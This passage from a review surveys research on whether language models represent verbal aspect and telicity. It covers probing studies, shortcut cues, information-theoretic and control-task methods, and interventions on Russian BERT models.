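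The models that Metheniti and colleagues tested sometimes made the opposite mistake and gave too little weight to the time phrase. "The Prime Minister made that declaration for months" has to mean that the Prime Minister kept making it, so the sentence is atelic. Most models labelled it telic, as it would be without "for months". They got it right only when "for months" came first and the verb was "has been making". Some models also mislabelled a sentence about the killing of Lincoln when the date came at the end, but not when it came at the start. Moving the date doesn't change the event, so here the models were responding to word order. The effect wasn't general, since moving "at noon" didn't help with the sentence about the fish.

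Zhao, Ngui and colleagues (2021), in *Do pretrained transformers infer telicity like humans?*, reversed the test by having models predict the preposition. They took sentences such as "John swam ___ 30 minutes" and checked whether "in" or "for" got the higher probability in the blank. They tested two sizes each of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) without fine-tuning, and gave 59 native English speakers the same choice. Another 60 people saw sentences with made-up verbs and nouns, like "John blicked three daxes ___ 2 hours", where nobody could rely on a verb's usual label.

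With real verbs, the models chose much as people did, mostly "for" after atelic verbs and "in" after telic ones. But just over half of the people chose "for" in "John died ___ 10 minutes", although dying is a standard example of a telic event. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these people may have imagined John being resuscitated.

With made-up words, both people and models chose "for" more often as the unit of time grew from seconds to years, though for people the step from hours to weeks made no clear difference. This is partly reasonable, since reaching a summit takes a moment while knowing someone can last years. But "for years" is also a common phrase regardless of what comes before it.

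Zhao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices, then measured how much worse it fitted when they removed either the linguistic cue or the time unit. A larger drop in fit means that the choices depended more on the removed factor. The drops come from different amounts of data for people and for RoBERTa-large, so only the relative importance of the two factors can be compared between people and RoBERTa-large.

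| Linguistic cue | People: without the cue | People: without the time unit | RoBERTa-large: without the cue | RoBERTa-large: without the time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object ("daxes", "a dax", "three daxes") | 120 | 72 | 2,328 | 668 |
| Result phrase ("blicked it empty") | 235 | 63 | 14 | 60 |
| Rest of the sentence | 155 | 8 | 86 | 211 |

The last row comes from items with two versions, both containing "not finished". One version continues "but he has not finished it", so John is still blicking and the blank should be "for". The other continues "but Mary has not finished it", which suggests that John has finished and that the blank should be "in". To fill both blanks correctly, a model has to work out who has not finished.

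People chose accordingly, and the time unit hardly affected their choices. Three of the four models chose "in" more often in the Mary version than in the other, but none of the three reliably favoured it there. BERT-base chose "in" less often in the Mary version. All four models depended more on the time unit than on who had finished. The three models' shift is still some evidence that they used more than isolated words, though it comes from only eight sentence templates.

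Another simple rule is to label a sentence atelic or imperfective if it contains an expression of frequency such as "always", "every" or "on Fridays". The models that Metheniti and colleagues tested followed this rule unevenly. All except XLNet correctly labelled "I always spill milk when I pour it in my mug" atelic, but "I eat a fish for lunch on Fridays" was a typical source of errors. Even when the rule gives the right label, it can mislead about event structure. The Friday habit has no endpoint, but the speaker presumably finishes the fish each time, so a model that took "atelic" to mean "unfinished" would label the sentence correctly but misrepresent each meal.

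### The object

The object's determiner and number control whether it sets an endpoint, so "ate an apple" has one but "ate apples" does not. In the items with real words, people chose "in" after objects with "a", "the" or a number ("built three houses"), and "for" after bare plurals ("built houses"). The models made the same choices for numbers and bare plurals but chose "for" too often after "a" and "the".

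The models also favoured "in" after "three daxes" but "for" after "a dax" when tested with made-up words. If blicking uses up daxes as eating uses up apples, one dax sets an endpoint just as well as three. A model would produce this pattern if it had learned only that numbers often go with "in", but not if it applied something like Krifka's principle. But in three of the four models, "a dax" raised the share of "in" compared with "daxes", so the determiner had some effect.

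The models did worse with result phrases. Adding "flat" to "John hammered the metal" gives the event a clear endpoint, and it led people to choose "in" over "for". The models still split about evenly or favoured "for". With made-up verbs, as in "he blicked it empty", the result phrase also made people choose "in" more often, but only about half the time, so the phrase seems to need a familiar verb to have its full effect.

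Xia and colleagues used the choice between "in" and "for" to label real speech. Their study appeared in September 2026, but the language model in it is GPT-2, from 2019. The *surprisal* of a token is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For each utterance of *n* tokens they computed

Δ*S* = [*S*(utterance + "for an hour") − *S*(utterance + "in an hour")] / (*n* + 3)

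where *S* is the total surprisal, and labelled the utterance telic if the result was positive. They then trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from 12 features of the utterance, such as the type of verb and whether a determiner follows it.

In children's speech, the determiner alone is almost enough to predict the label. The classifier gave it a weight of 16.07, compared with 3.79 for the next largest, and labeled every example correctly. In adults' speech to children, the determiner's weight was −0.02, and verbs such as "arrive" and "fall" had the largest weight. The classifier was 93% accurate on this speech, compared with about 88% for always answering "atelic". Xia and colleagues conclude that children first rely on the determiner as a sign of telicity and later shift to the verb's meaning.

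That conclusion depends on GPT-2's labels being good, and they don't seem to be. If having a determiner after the verb matches every label in children's speech, then "I pushed the cart" is labeled telic and "he fell down" atelic, and both labels are wrong. Three linguists judged a sample of 200 utterances, and GPT-2's labels matched their verdict 70.5% of the time, while labeling every utterance atelic would have matched it 77% of the time. A more lenient comparison put GPT-2's agreement at 87.5%. The apparent shift in adults' speech is also doubtful, because the distance between verb and determiner had a large weight there and may carry much of the same information as the determiner's presence.

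The study is better evidence about GPT-2 than about children. For short, simple utterances, a single word after the verb perfectly predicted whether GPT-2 would assign a higher probability to "in an hour" or "for an hour", although such a perfect fit over so much messy speech needs replicating. A model can therefore pass an "in"/"for" test on many simple sentences using very little information.

### Words that dictate the verb form

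Some cues fully determine aspect. In Russian, an infinitive after "begin" must be imperfective, so "he began to write the letter" is *on nachal pisat' pis'mo*, never *on nachal napisat' pis'mo*. "Finish" also takes the imperfective, as in *on zakonchil pisat' pis'mo* ("he finished writing the letter"), even though the letter is done. A model can get the aspect right in both sentences by learning which infinitives follow these verbs, without representing that the letter is complete only in the second.

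Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024), in *RuBLiMP*, built cue words with a similar effect into a large benchmark of Russian grammar. They searched Wikipedia, news and books for sentences that contained an imperfective verb and a word from a list of cues, then swapped the verb for its perfective partner to make an ungrammatical twin. The benchmark has 1,000 such pairs for each of three kinds of cue:

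| Kind of cue | Cue words | Example, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | *dolgo* ("for a long time") and near-synonyms | The question long remained open. |
| Repetition | "every" with a time noun, adverbs such as "hourly" | She sent flowers every year. |
| Negated advice | "not" with words for "should" or "need" | This isn't worth paying attention to. |

A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the original sentence than to its twin. The best of 25 models, ruGPT-3.5-13B, passed 97% to 98.5% of each kind of item, and people passed every item in a smaller sample. ruBERT-base, with about 1% as many parameters, passed 95% to 97%. Multilingual BERT passed only 54% to 62%.

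In many Russian sentences, swapping the aspect changes the meaning but leaves the sentence grammatical, so a model has no error to detect. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore needed contexts that rule out the perfective, and cue words mark such contexts reliably. But a model can then pass by learning that imperfectives follow *dolgo*. In negated advice, the imperfective is required whether or not the action advised against has an endpoint.

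The correct verb is imperfective in every item, so a model that always gave the imperfective verb a higher probability would get a perfect score without even using the cue words. One model, xglm-1.7B, scores 50% on the whole benchmark, which is chance, but 74% to 77% on the aspect items. A general bias towards imperfectives could explain this, although the model's scores on other kinds of item vary so widely that its high aspect scores may be a coincidence.

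### When using a cue is a shortcut

Not every use of a cue should count against a model, because some cues are evidence about the event, and a model that represents events should respond to them. For example, a reader who ignored "for an hour" in "she mowed the lawn for an hour" would think that she finished mowing it.

People rely on surface cues too. In an experiment that Metheniti and colleagues cite, Todorova and colleagues (2000) found that readers slowed down when a time phrase clashed with the rest of the sentence, which suggests that they had already settled on an interpretation and had to revise it. Children may even learn event structure through surface cues. Xia and colleagues draw on *syntactic bootstrapping*, the theory that children work out what verbs mean partly from the grammatical patterns around them. By about three, children reliably take particles such as "up" as a sign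 that an event is complete, but many don't distinguish "drink milk" from "drink a glass of milk" as adults do until after five.

The important question is how a model uses the cue. One model might have learned to answer "atelic" whenever "for" is followed by a length of time. Another might treat "for an hour" as evidence about how far the mowing got and weigh it against the rest of the text. Both would give the same answer for "she mowed the lawn for an hour" and for almost every sentence in an ordinary test set.

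Changing a cue such as "for an hour" can help show whether a model relies on the cue or represents the event. "She mowed until it got dark and did the rest of the lawn on Sunday" has no "for", but the lawn was still unfinished on the first evening. "For an hour, she mowed the lawn" moves the phrase to the start but describes the same event as "She mowed the lawn for an hour". In "She mowed the lawn for an hour, and by then there was nothing left to cut", the second clause shows that she finished the lawn, and this should override the cue. A model has taken a shortcut if it succeeds when the cue is in its usual place but fails when the cue is removed, moved or contradicted.

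By this standard, several of the successes above relied at least partly on shortcuts. The verb-only classifier failed once its verbs no longer revealed the label. BERT and related models labelled "made that declaration" correctly until "for months" contradicted it, and the models that Zhao and colleagues tested followed the time unit even when the sentence specified who had finished. These results are from older models and don't show which shortcuts current ones use. RuBLiMP's aspect items can't expose this kind of shortcut in any model, because the cue word is always present and always indicates the right answer. High scores from a sum of embeddings have the same weakness, as do interventions derived from sentences with cue words.

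A model that fails on an altered sentence may still represent event structure. It may have represented the unfinished lawn correctly but given more weight to a misleading cue when it chose its answer. Not every failure is a sign of a shortcut, either, since even people were evenly split on "he blicked it empty". Success can also mislead, because removing one cue often adds another. For example, "until it got dark" is also a time phrase, and a model could have learned that it usually goes with atelic descriptions.

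## What a successful probe does and does not establish

When a probe succeeds, researchers usually say that the model "encodes" aspect. In the exact sense that information theory gives this phrase, almost any model encodes aspect, including one with random weights.

### How much information a probe reveals

Suppose that half the sentences in a test set are perfective and half are imperfective. Before seeing a sentence, nobody can do better than guess its label *A*. The *entropy* H(*A*) measures this uncertainty, and for a balanced two-way label it is exactly 1 bit. Once we have the hidden state *h*, some smaller uncertainty H(*A* | *h*) remains. The difference is the *mutual information* between the label and the hidden state:

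I(*A*; *h*) = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *h*)

To compute H(*A* | *h*) directly, we would need the true probability of each label given every possible hidden state, which nobody has. A probe estimates these probabilities. Its loss, called the *cross-entropy*, is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability it gives to the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

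loss = H(*A* | *h*) + average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones

The divergence is never negative, so the loss can't be smaller than the true remaining uncertainty. It follows that

I(*A*; *h*) ≥ H(*A*) − loss

For example, a probe with a loss of 0.1 bit on new sentences typically gives the correct label a probability of about 0.93 (2 to the power −0.1). The hidden state then contains at least 0.9 bit (1 − 0.1) of the possible 1 bit of information about aspect.

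Accuracy alone gives a weaker bound. A probe that is right 95% of the time on a balanced two-way label reveals at least 0.71 bit of information about the label. For the four English verb patterns, where the maximum is 2 bits, the best layer's score of 0.98 corresponds to at least about 1.8 bits. The score of 0.90 from word pieces alone corresponds to at least about 1.4 bits.

A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the hidden state. A loss of 0.9 bit shows that the state contains at least 0.1 bit of information about aspect, but the state could contain the whole bit in a form that this probe can't recover. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. The loss has to be measured on sentences outside the training set, since a probe can memorise its training labels.

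### The sentence already contains the information

The model computes *h* from the sentence *S*. By the *data-processing inequality*, a computation can't add information about the label that its input lacked:

I(*A*; *h*) ≤ I(*A*; *S*)

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states in BERT, then the hidden states identify the sentence, and so contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the words do. This assumption is mild, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. It also holds for most networks with random weights, so their hidden states contain just as much of this information as BERT's.

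The 0.9 bit is therefore a fact about English. Anyone who sees "was building" can tell that the verb is progressive, so a hidden state that preserves the sentence must contain that information too. Other sentences don't determine the label. "I ran", for example, can be telic or atelic, and a hidden state that encodes only that sentence can't determine which.

The argument assumes an ideal decoder that already has every relevant fact about the world. Such a decoder can infer from "Pollini played Opus 111 for two weeks" that he played it repeatedly, so a model that has learned how long the sonata lasts adds no information in this sense. But the model may turn the sentence into a hidden state from which a linear probe, which has no facts about Beethoven of its own, can recover the repetition. A successful probe can therefore show that the model has made information *easier to extract*, which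 is a real achievement but different from containing the information.

One way to measure what context adds to a hidden state is to compare it with a vector that ignores context. Pimentel and colleagues did this for parts of speech in eleven languages, using a multilingual version of BERT and an older kind of word vector called fastText. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the word's fastText vector and to 0.23 bits given BERT's hidden state, so context added only 0.16 bits. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in five of the eleven languages.

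In the other six languages, BERT's estimated advantage was zero or negative. The hidden state identifies the word, so it can't actually contain less information than the word does, and the probes must have failed to extract some of it. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT was ahead in every language, by at most 12% of the original uncertainty.

Aspect probes on hidden states need to be compared with probes on the verb's own word vector. If the word-vector probe predicts telicity just as well, the model hasn't made anything about the clause easier to extract.

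### Control tasks

A flexible probe may succeed by learning the task itself rather than by using what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a *control task* with meaningless labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "shed" might always be labelled an adverb. Grammar does not help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

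They tested probes on hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones, so its extra flexibility mostly helped it memorise. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags.

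Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is a large part of learning a language. A control task also removes ambiguity, because it must label "love" always as a noun or always as a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting a model scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests in the study suggested that this probe learned the least by itself. The study questions the assumption that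 success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. This assumption does seem too strong, because a hidden state that identifies the word contains everything needed to look up the word's random tag.

A control task for aspect could assign a random label to every verb form, for example making "building" perfective and "running" imperfective. High selectivity would then show that the probe hadn't simply memorised the verb forms. But a probe that relied entirely on "-ing" would also be highly selective, because the ending predicts the real labels but not the random ones.

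A control task can instead test whether a probe relies on a particular cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions succeed more often, but not which states at a given position succeed. All 50 main probes beat this control.

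The equivalent control for telicity would be to shuffle the labels among sentences that share a verb form and a time phrase. A probe that beat it would have to use something else in the sentence.

### Description length and untrained models

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the labels from a model's hidden states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for *n* sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob.

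In their *online code*, she sends the first small block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With *K* possible labels and a first block of *t*₁ sentences, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1)

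where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels. If the probe does well after a few examples, the code is short. A second method charges for the complexity of the probe directly and gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test with a flexible probe. At ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones, so code length, unlike accuracy, ranked the two tasks correctly.

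They also compared ELMo with a version in which they kept the trained embeddings but replaced the weights of the layers above with random ones. The results for part of speech were:

| Hidden states from | Accuracy | Online code length |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 91.3% | 462 kilobits |
| First layer, random weights | 95.7% | 294 kilobits |
| First layer, trained weights | 97.8% | 192 kilobits |

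More than half of the reduction in code length from the embedding layer to the trained layer also appears with random weights. Even an untrained layer mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, which helps a probe that takes one word's vector at a time as input. In an aspect study, such a layer could add information about "was" or "an" to the hidden state at the verb for a probe to use. Some of the rise in probe accuracy from the embedding layer to the middle layers may therefore not result from training.

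These methods still can't distinguish event structure from surface cues. A short code means the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, and surface cues produce very simple patterns. Training could also make these cues easier to extract, for example by bringing the hidden states of all "-ing" forms closer together.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers probe a BERT-type model for telicity, using the hidden state at the verb. They have 1,000 training sentences and a separate test set, both balanced between telic and atelic. **All the numbers here are invented.**

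| Input to the probe | Labels | Accuracy | Loss | Information, at least | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb's embedding | real | 0.80 | 0.65 bit | 0.35 bit | 780 bits |
| Middle layer, untrained | real | 0.84 | 0.58 bit | 0.42 bit | 720 bits |
| Middle layer, trained | real | 0.97 | 0.10 bit | 0.90 bit | 300 bits |
| Middle layer, trained | random for each verb form | 0.70 | 0.80 bit | 0.20 bit | 900 bits |

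Sending the labels uncompressed would take 1,000 bits. The probe on the trained layer uses far fewer bits than this, and far fewer than the probes on the embedding and the untrained layer. Its selectivity is 27 points, and by the standards above, this is a very good result.

Suppose that in 99% of the sentences, the label is telic exactly when a determiner follows the verb. A rule that used only the determiner would be 99% accurate, with a loss of about 0.08 bits. The probe does no better than that, so it may be detecting only the determiner.

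The researchers could write new sentences in which the determiner is misleading, such as "she painted the fence for an hour" (atelic) and "she painted it in an hour" (telic). If accuracy fell to 0.15, the probe would have been relying on the determiner. If it stayed at 0.90, the probe might be using either the event's endpoint or the words "in" and "for".

### Information that a task did not require

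Even if a telicity probe passed every test of this kind, the model's output might not depend on what the probe detected. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can decode a property from a model even when the model's training task did not require it. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For some models, they used 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. For the others, they used the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both groups for tense.

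For one type of model, probes for tense were 82.8% accurate when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% accurate when it had varied normally, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for the other types of model and for probes that detected whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

Most of the tense information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained on a much larger body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for the same type of model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In artificial tests, they could also decode properties that were random noise irrelevant to the task, with accuracy well above chance.

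The experiment shows that the training task wasn't the reason tense was decodable. It doesn't show that the trained models ignored tense, since a property that never varied in training can still affect the output when it does vary. The models were also small networks of a type no longer used for language models.

Current models also retain information they weren't asked for. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three models an image and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Linear probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything the researchers tested for, including the sphere's material and the colours of other objects. Some of this information remained in the scores the models gave to possible next words, although a yes-or-no answer doesn't require it.

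A language model answering "Was she outdoors?" about a woman building a shed might retain information about whether the shed was finished, even though the question doesn't depend on it. It is therefore best to ask whether the model uses aspect to produce a particular output. A model that has to continue all kinds of text presumably benefits somewhere from information about whether an event reached its endpoint, but that doesn't mean it uses this information to answer "Is there a shed now?"

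### When probes and interventions disagree

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) probed and intervened on the same hidden states. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes, which it learned to do without error. A vision transformer is an image model with the same basic design as a language model. It divides an image into square patches, each with its own hidden state, and has one extra position, the CLS token, for classifying the whole image.

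In one experiment, a model counted the shapes in two images, the first containing shapes A and B and the second containing only A. Copying A's middle-layer hidden state from the first run into the second changed the model's answer from one to two, even though A was in both images. A's hidden state therefore contained information about the rest of the first image, although linear probes recovered the count only poorly from such states.

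The pattern reversed in the final layers. Probes on the shapes' hidden states were over 90% accurate, but copying those states no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same patterns.

Half of this result is less surprising than it looks, because if the model takes its answer from the CLS token, nothing after the last layer can use the shapes' hidden states, whatever they contain. The poor decodability in the middle layers may also be partly due to limited training data, since Huang and Chang had only 750 training images for vectors with 768 dimensions. Still, the probes scored best in the wrong places, and a researcher who intervened only there would have missed the shapes' influence in the middle layers.

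Katinskaia and Yangarber found information about Russian aspect in BERT's final hidden state at the verb. This finding may help explain how the model chooses a verb form, but that state can't influence the model's predictions for any other word.

A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a linear probe for whether a statement is true. They ran it on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, while the model judged statements under an instruction to answer incorrectly. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions called features, gave them

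*h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ, and so *w·h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*w·d*ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active, *d*ᵢ is its direction and *w* is the probe's weight vector. They ranked the features by the size of *w·d*ᵢ, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. They ranked them again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each. The two top-200 lists had only 22 features in common.

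They then removed sets of 16 features from the hidden states. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of the statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The study also covers only one layer of one model. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction as a whole did matter.

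A telicity probe's direction could be mixed in the same way. One component might affect whether the model infers that there is a shed, while others track determiners or office prose and affect only the probe's score.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

If a probe recovers the correct answer on questions the model gets wrong, this does not show that the model lost the information on the way to its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden state contain *Z* exactly. The model gives a score of 0 to the first answer and *Z* − 2 to the second, then picks the answer with the higher score. The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always picks the first answer and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state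 is right every time, but *Z* can also be calculated from the second score, so the output scores still contain the information.

They also tested a real model, Pythia-1.4B, on prompts that pair names with tasks. The model had to give the task paired with one of the names. At the end of training, a probe on the final hidden state had no detectable advantage over a probe on the model's output scores, on 193 questions that the model got wrong. With so little data, this doesn't prove that the hidden state and the output scores contain the same information.

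Suppose a probe correctly indicates that a shed is unfinished, but the model answers "yes" to "Is there a shed now?" The model may still be using the information, so researchers should check the probability of "yes". If it is 0.95 after "she built a shed" and 0.60 after "she was building a shed", the model has responded to the difference between the sentences, even though its answer is the same.

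### What probes can still do

Defenders of probes can accept all of this and reply that probes show researchers where to intervene. A 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model has 640 hidden states, each with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can't try every possible change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, recommends using probes to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

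There is good evidence that probes can help researchers find where to intervene in a model. In the Pythia experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha used a probe's prediction to push the model's hidden states towards a different answer. At the end of training, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The model may not normally use the direction they pushed in, but pushing in it could change the model's answers. Huang and Chang's results suggest also intervening in some places where probes do poorly. For aspect, a good telicity probe would be a reason to intervene on its direction and see whether the model's conclusions about the shed change.

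Defenders can also argue that a failed probe is informative. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a model doesn't encode a property, and the one-way bound supports them. But the warning has less force when the probe has plenty of training data and receives the vectors for the right tokens, and when the same kind of probe succeeds on comparable properties. The network that did poorly on Post and colleagues' aspect labels didn't meet these conditions, because it received the same averaged vector for every event in a sentence.

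The model's own answers provide another check on a probe. The model computes its answer from the final hidden state at the position where it answers, so by the data-processing inequality that state contains at least as much information as the answer. If the model correctly judges whether the shed was finished 90% of the time and a probe on that state is right only 60% of the time, the probe is missing information that the state contains. If flexible, well-trained probes recovered verb patterns from every layer but nothing about endpoints beyond the usual cues, and the model also answered questions about endpoints at chance, that would be strong evidence against the used-structure hypothesis for that model.

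## What happens when aspect information is changed inside the model

In *Probing the Category of Verbal Aspect in Transformer Language Models*, Katinskaia and Yangarber edited information about aspect inside Russian models. Klerings and colleagues did so in models writing English. In both studies, the edits changed which verb forms the models produced. It is less clear what the edits changed inside the models, and neither study tested whether they also changed the models' inferences about the event.

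### How a Russian model chooses an aspect

Katinskaia and Yangarber studied Russian versions of BERT and RoBERTa, mainly BERT-large, which has 24 layers. These models fill in blanks, so each test item is a passage with a verb hidden. The model succeeds if it favours the aspect of the hidden verb.

Some Russian contexts allow only one aspect. "The wind always blew on the coast" needs the imperfective *dul*, and "suddenly the wind blew sharply" needs the perfective *dunul*. Other contexts allow both. In "I already rang the clinic and called the doctor", a Russian speaker can use either *pozvonil* (perfective) or *zvonil* (imperfective) for "rang", with a slight difference in meaning.

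The researchers collected 750 single-aspect contexts, half of them perfective, and 496 either-aspect contexts. To find the either-aspect contexts, they started from language exercises in which learners had typed the "wrong" aspect but native speakers had judged the answer acceptable. Two native speakers then labelled the data, agreeing on 84.5% of cases and settling the rest by discussion.

The study scores the model's choice in two ways:

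- *Iterative masking* compares the two forms of the original verb, such as *pozvonil* and *zvonil*. BERT splits many Russian verbs into several tokens, so the method fills in each form piece by piece and averages the probabilities of the pieces.
- *Aspect inference* ignores the original verb. It takes the 12,000 most probable tokens for the blank, keeps those that are whole verbs, and checks whether the perfective or the imperfective ones have more probability in total.

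In single-aspect contexts, predictions from BERT-large's last six to eight layers were right 85% to 88% of the time with iterative masking and 82% to 88% with aspect inference. When Katinskaia and Yangarber took predictions from the first 12 layers instead, the model mostly favoured one aspect whatever the passage was about.

Accuracy was much lower in either-aspect contexts, as it should be when both forms are acceptable. The model still picked the original form more than half the time, but its probabilities for the two forms were much closer than in single-aspect contexts.

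Obvious cue words such as "always" and "suddenly" don't explain all of the model's success. About 70% of the single-aspect contexts it got right contained none of the cue words on the researchers' lists. The lists are incomplete, so some of these contexts probably contain other cues.

### Finding a subspace for boundedness

Katinskaia and Yangarber wanted to edit a feature of meaning and see whether the verb form changed too. They chose boundedness because, on the linguistic theory they adopt, it determines aspect in Russian. Speakers use the perfective for actions that reach a limit and the imperfective for actions that don't.

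They needed examples of bounded and unbounded actions, and used cue words to find them automatically:

| Label | Kind of cue | Examples, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Result | suddenly, finally, already |
| Bounded | Time taken | in five minutes |
| Bounded | Ability | be able to |
| Bounded | "Forget" verbs | forget to, promise to, manage to |
| Unbounded | Repetition | always, every evening |
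| Unbounded | "Begin" verbs | begin to, continue to, stop, finish |
| Unbounded | "Like" verbs | like to, know how to, avoid |

They collected 8,160 sentences for each label, hid the verb that the cue word relates to, and recorded the cue word's hidden state. The training vectors therefore come from words like "always" and "forgot", not from the verbs whose aspect is in question.

The next step was *iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* as a way to remove a property such as gender from word vectors. It works like this:

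1. Train a linear classifier to separate bounded from unbounded examples. Scale its weight vector to length 1 and call it *w*₁.
2. Remove the component along *w*₁ from every hidden state, replacing *h* with *h* − (*w*₁·*h*)*w*₁. The classifier now gives every example the same score, so it is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, since other directions may still separate the examples. Call its direction *w*₂ and remove that component too.
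4. Repeat until there are *m* directions.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, because the vectors no longer vary along those. The *m* directions together span a *subspace* for the property, and any hidden state splits into a part outside it and a part inside it:

*h* = *h*_N + Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ·*h*) *w*ᵢ

Here *h*_N is what would be left after removing all *m* components. Katinskaia and Yangarber used *m* = 20 for BERT-large, whose hidden states have 1,024 dimensions.

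The method finds only information that linear classifiers can use. In *Null It Out*, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the resulting vectors still classified 85.0% of the words correctly.

### Pushing the verb to one side or the other

Removing the subspace would show what the model does without it. Katinskaia and Yangarber instead used *AlterRep*, a method that Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. AlterRep leaves *h*_N alone and pushes the rest of the hidden state to a chosen side of every classifier. If each *w*ᵢ points towards "bounded", the two edited versions are

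- towards bounded: *h*⁺ = *h*_N + α Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ·*h*| *w*ᵢ
- towards unbounded: *h*⁻ = *h*_N − α Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ·*h*| *w*ᵢ

where α sets the strength of the push and is 4 in the Russian study.

If a hidden state has only two dimensions, *h* = (−3, 2), and there is a single direction, *w* = (1, 0), then *h* is on the unbounded side because its first coordinate is negative. Pushing it towards bounded gives (12, 2), and pushing it towards unbounded gives (−12, 2). The second coordinate stays the same. The push towards unbounded moves the first coordinate from −3 to −12 even though the state was already unbounded, so an edit can have an effect even when it matches the aspect of the passage.

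For each test passage, the researchers hid the verb, ran BERT up to a chosen layer, replaced the hidden state at the blank with *h*⁺ or *h*⁻, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did this for every layer. The largest changes in accuracy, in percentage points by aspect inference, were:

| Edit | Original verb | Single-aspect contexts | Either-aspect contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards unbounded | imperfective | +10.3 | +21 |
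| Towards unbounded | perfective | −18.3 | −26 |
| Towards bounded | imperfective | −11.7 | −17 |
| Towards bounded | perfective | +5.5 | +11 |

All eight changes are in the direction the theory predicts. However, a fall in accuracy means that the model makes more mistakes in single-aspect contexts, but only that it switches to the other acceptable form more often in either-aspect contexts.

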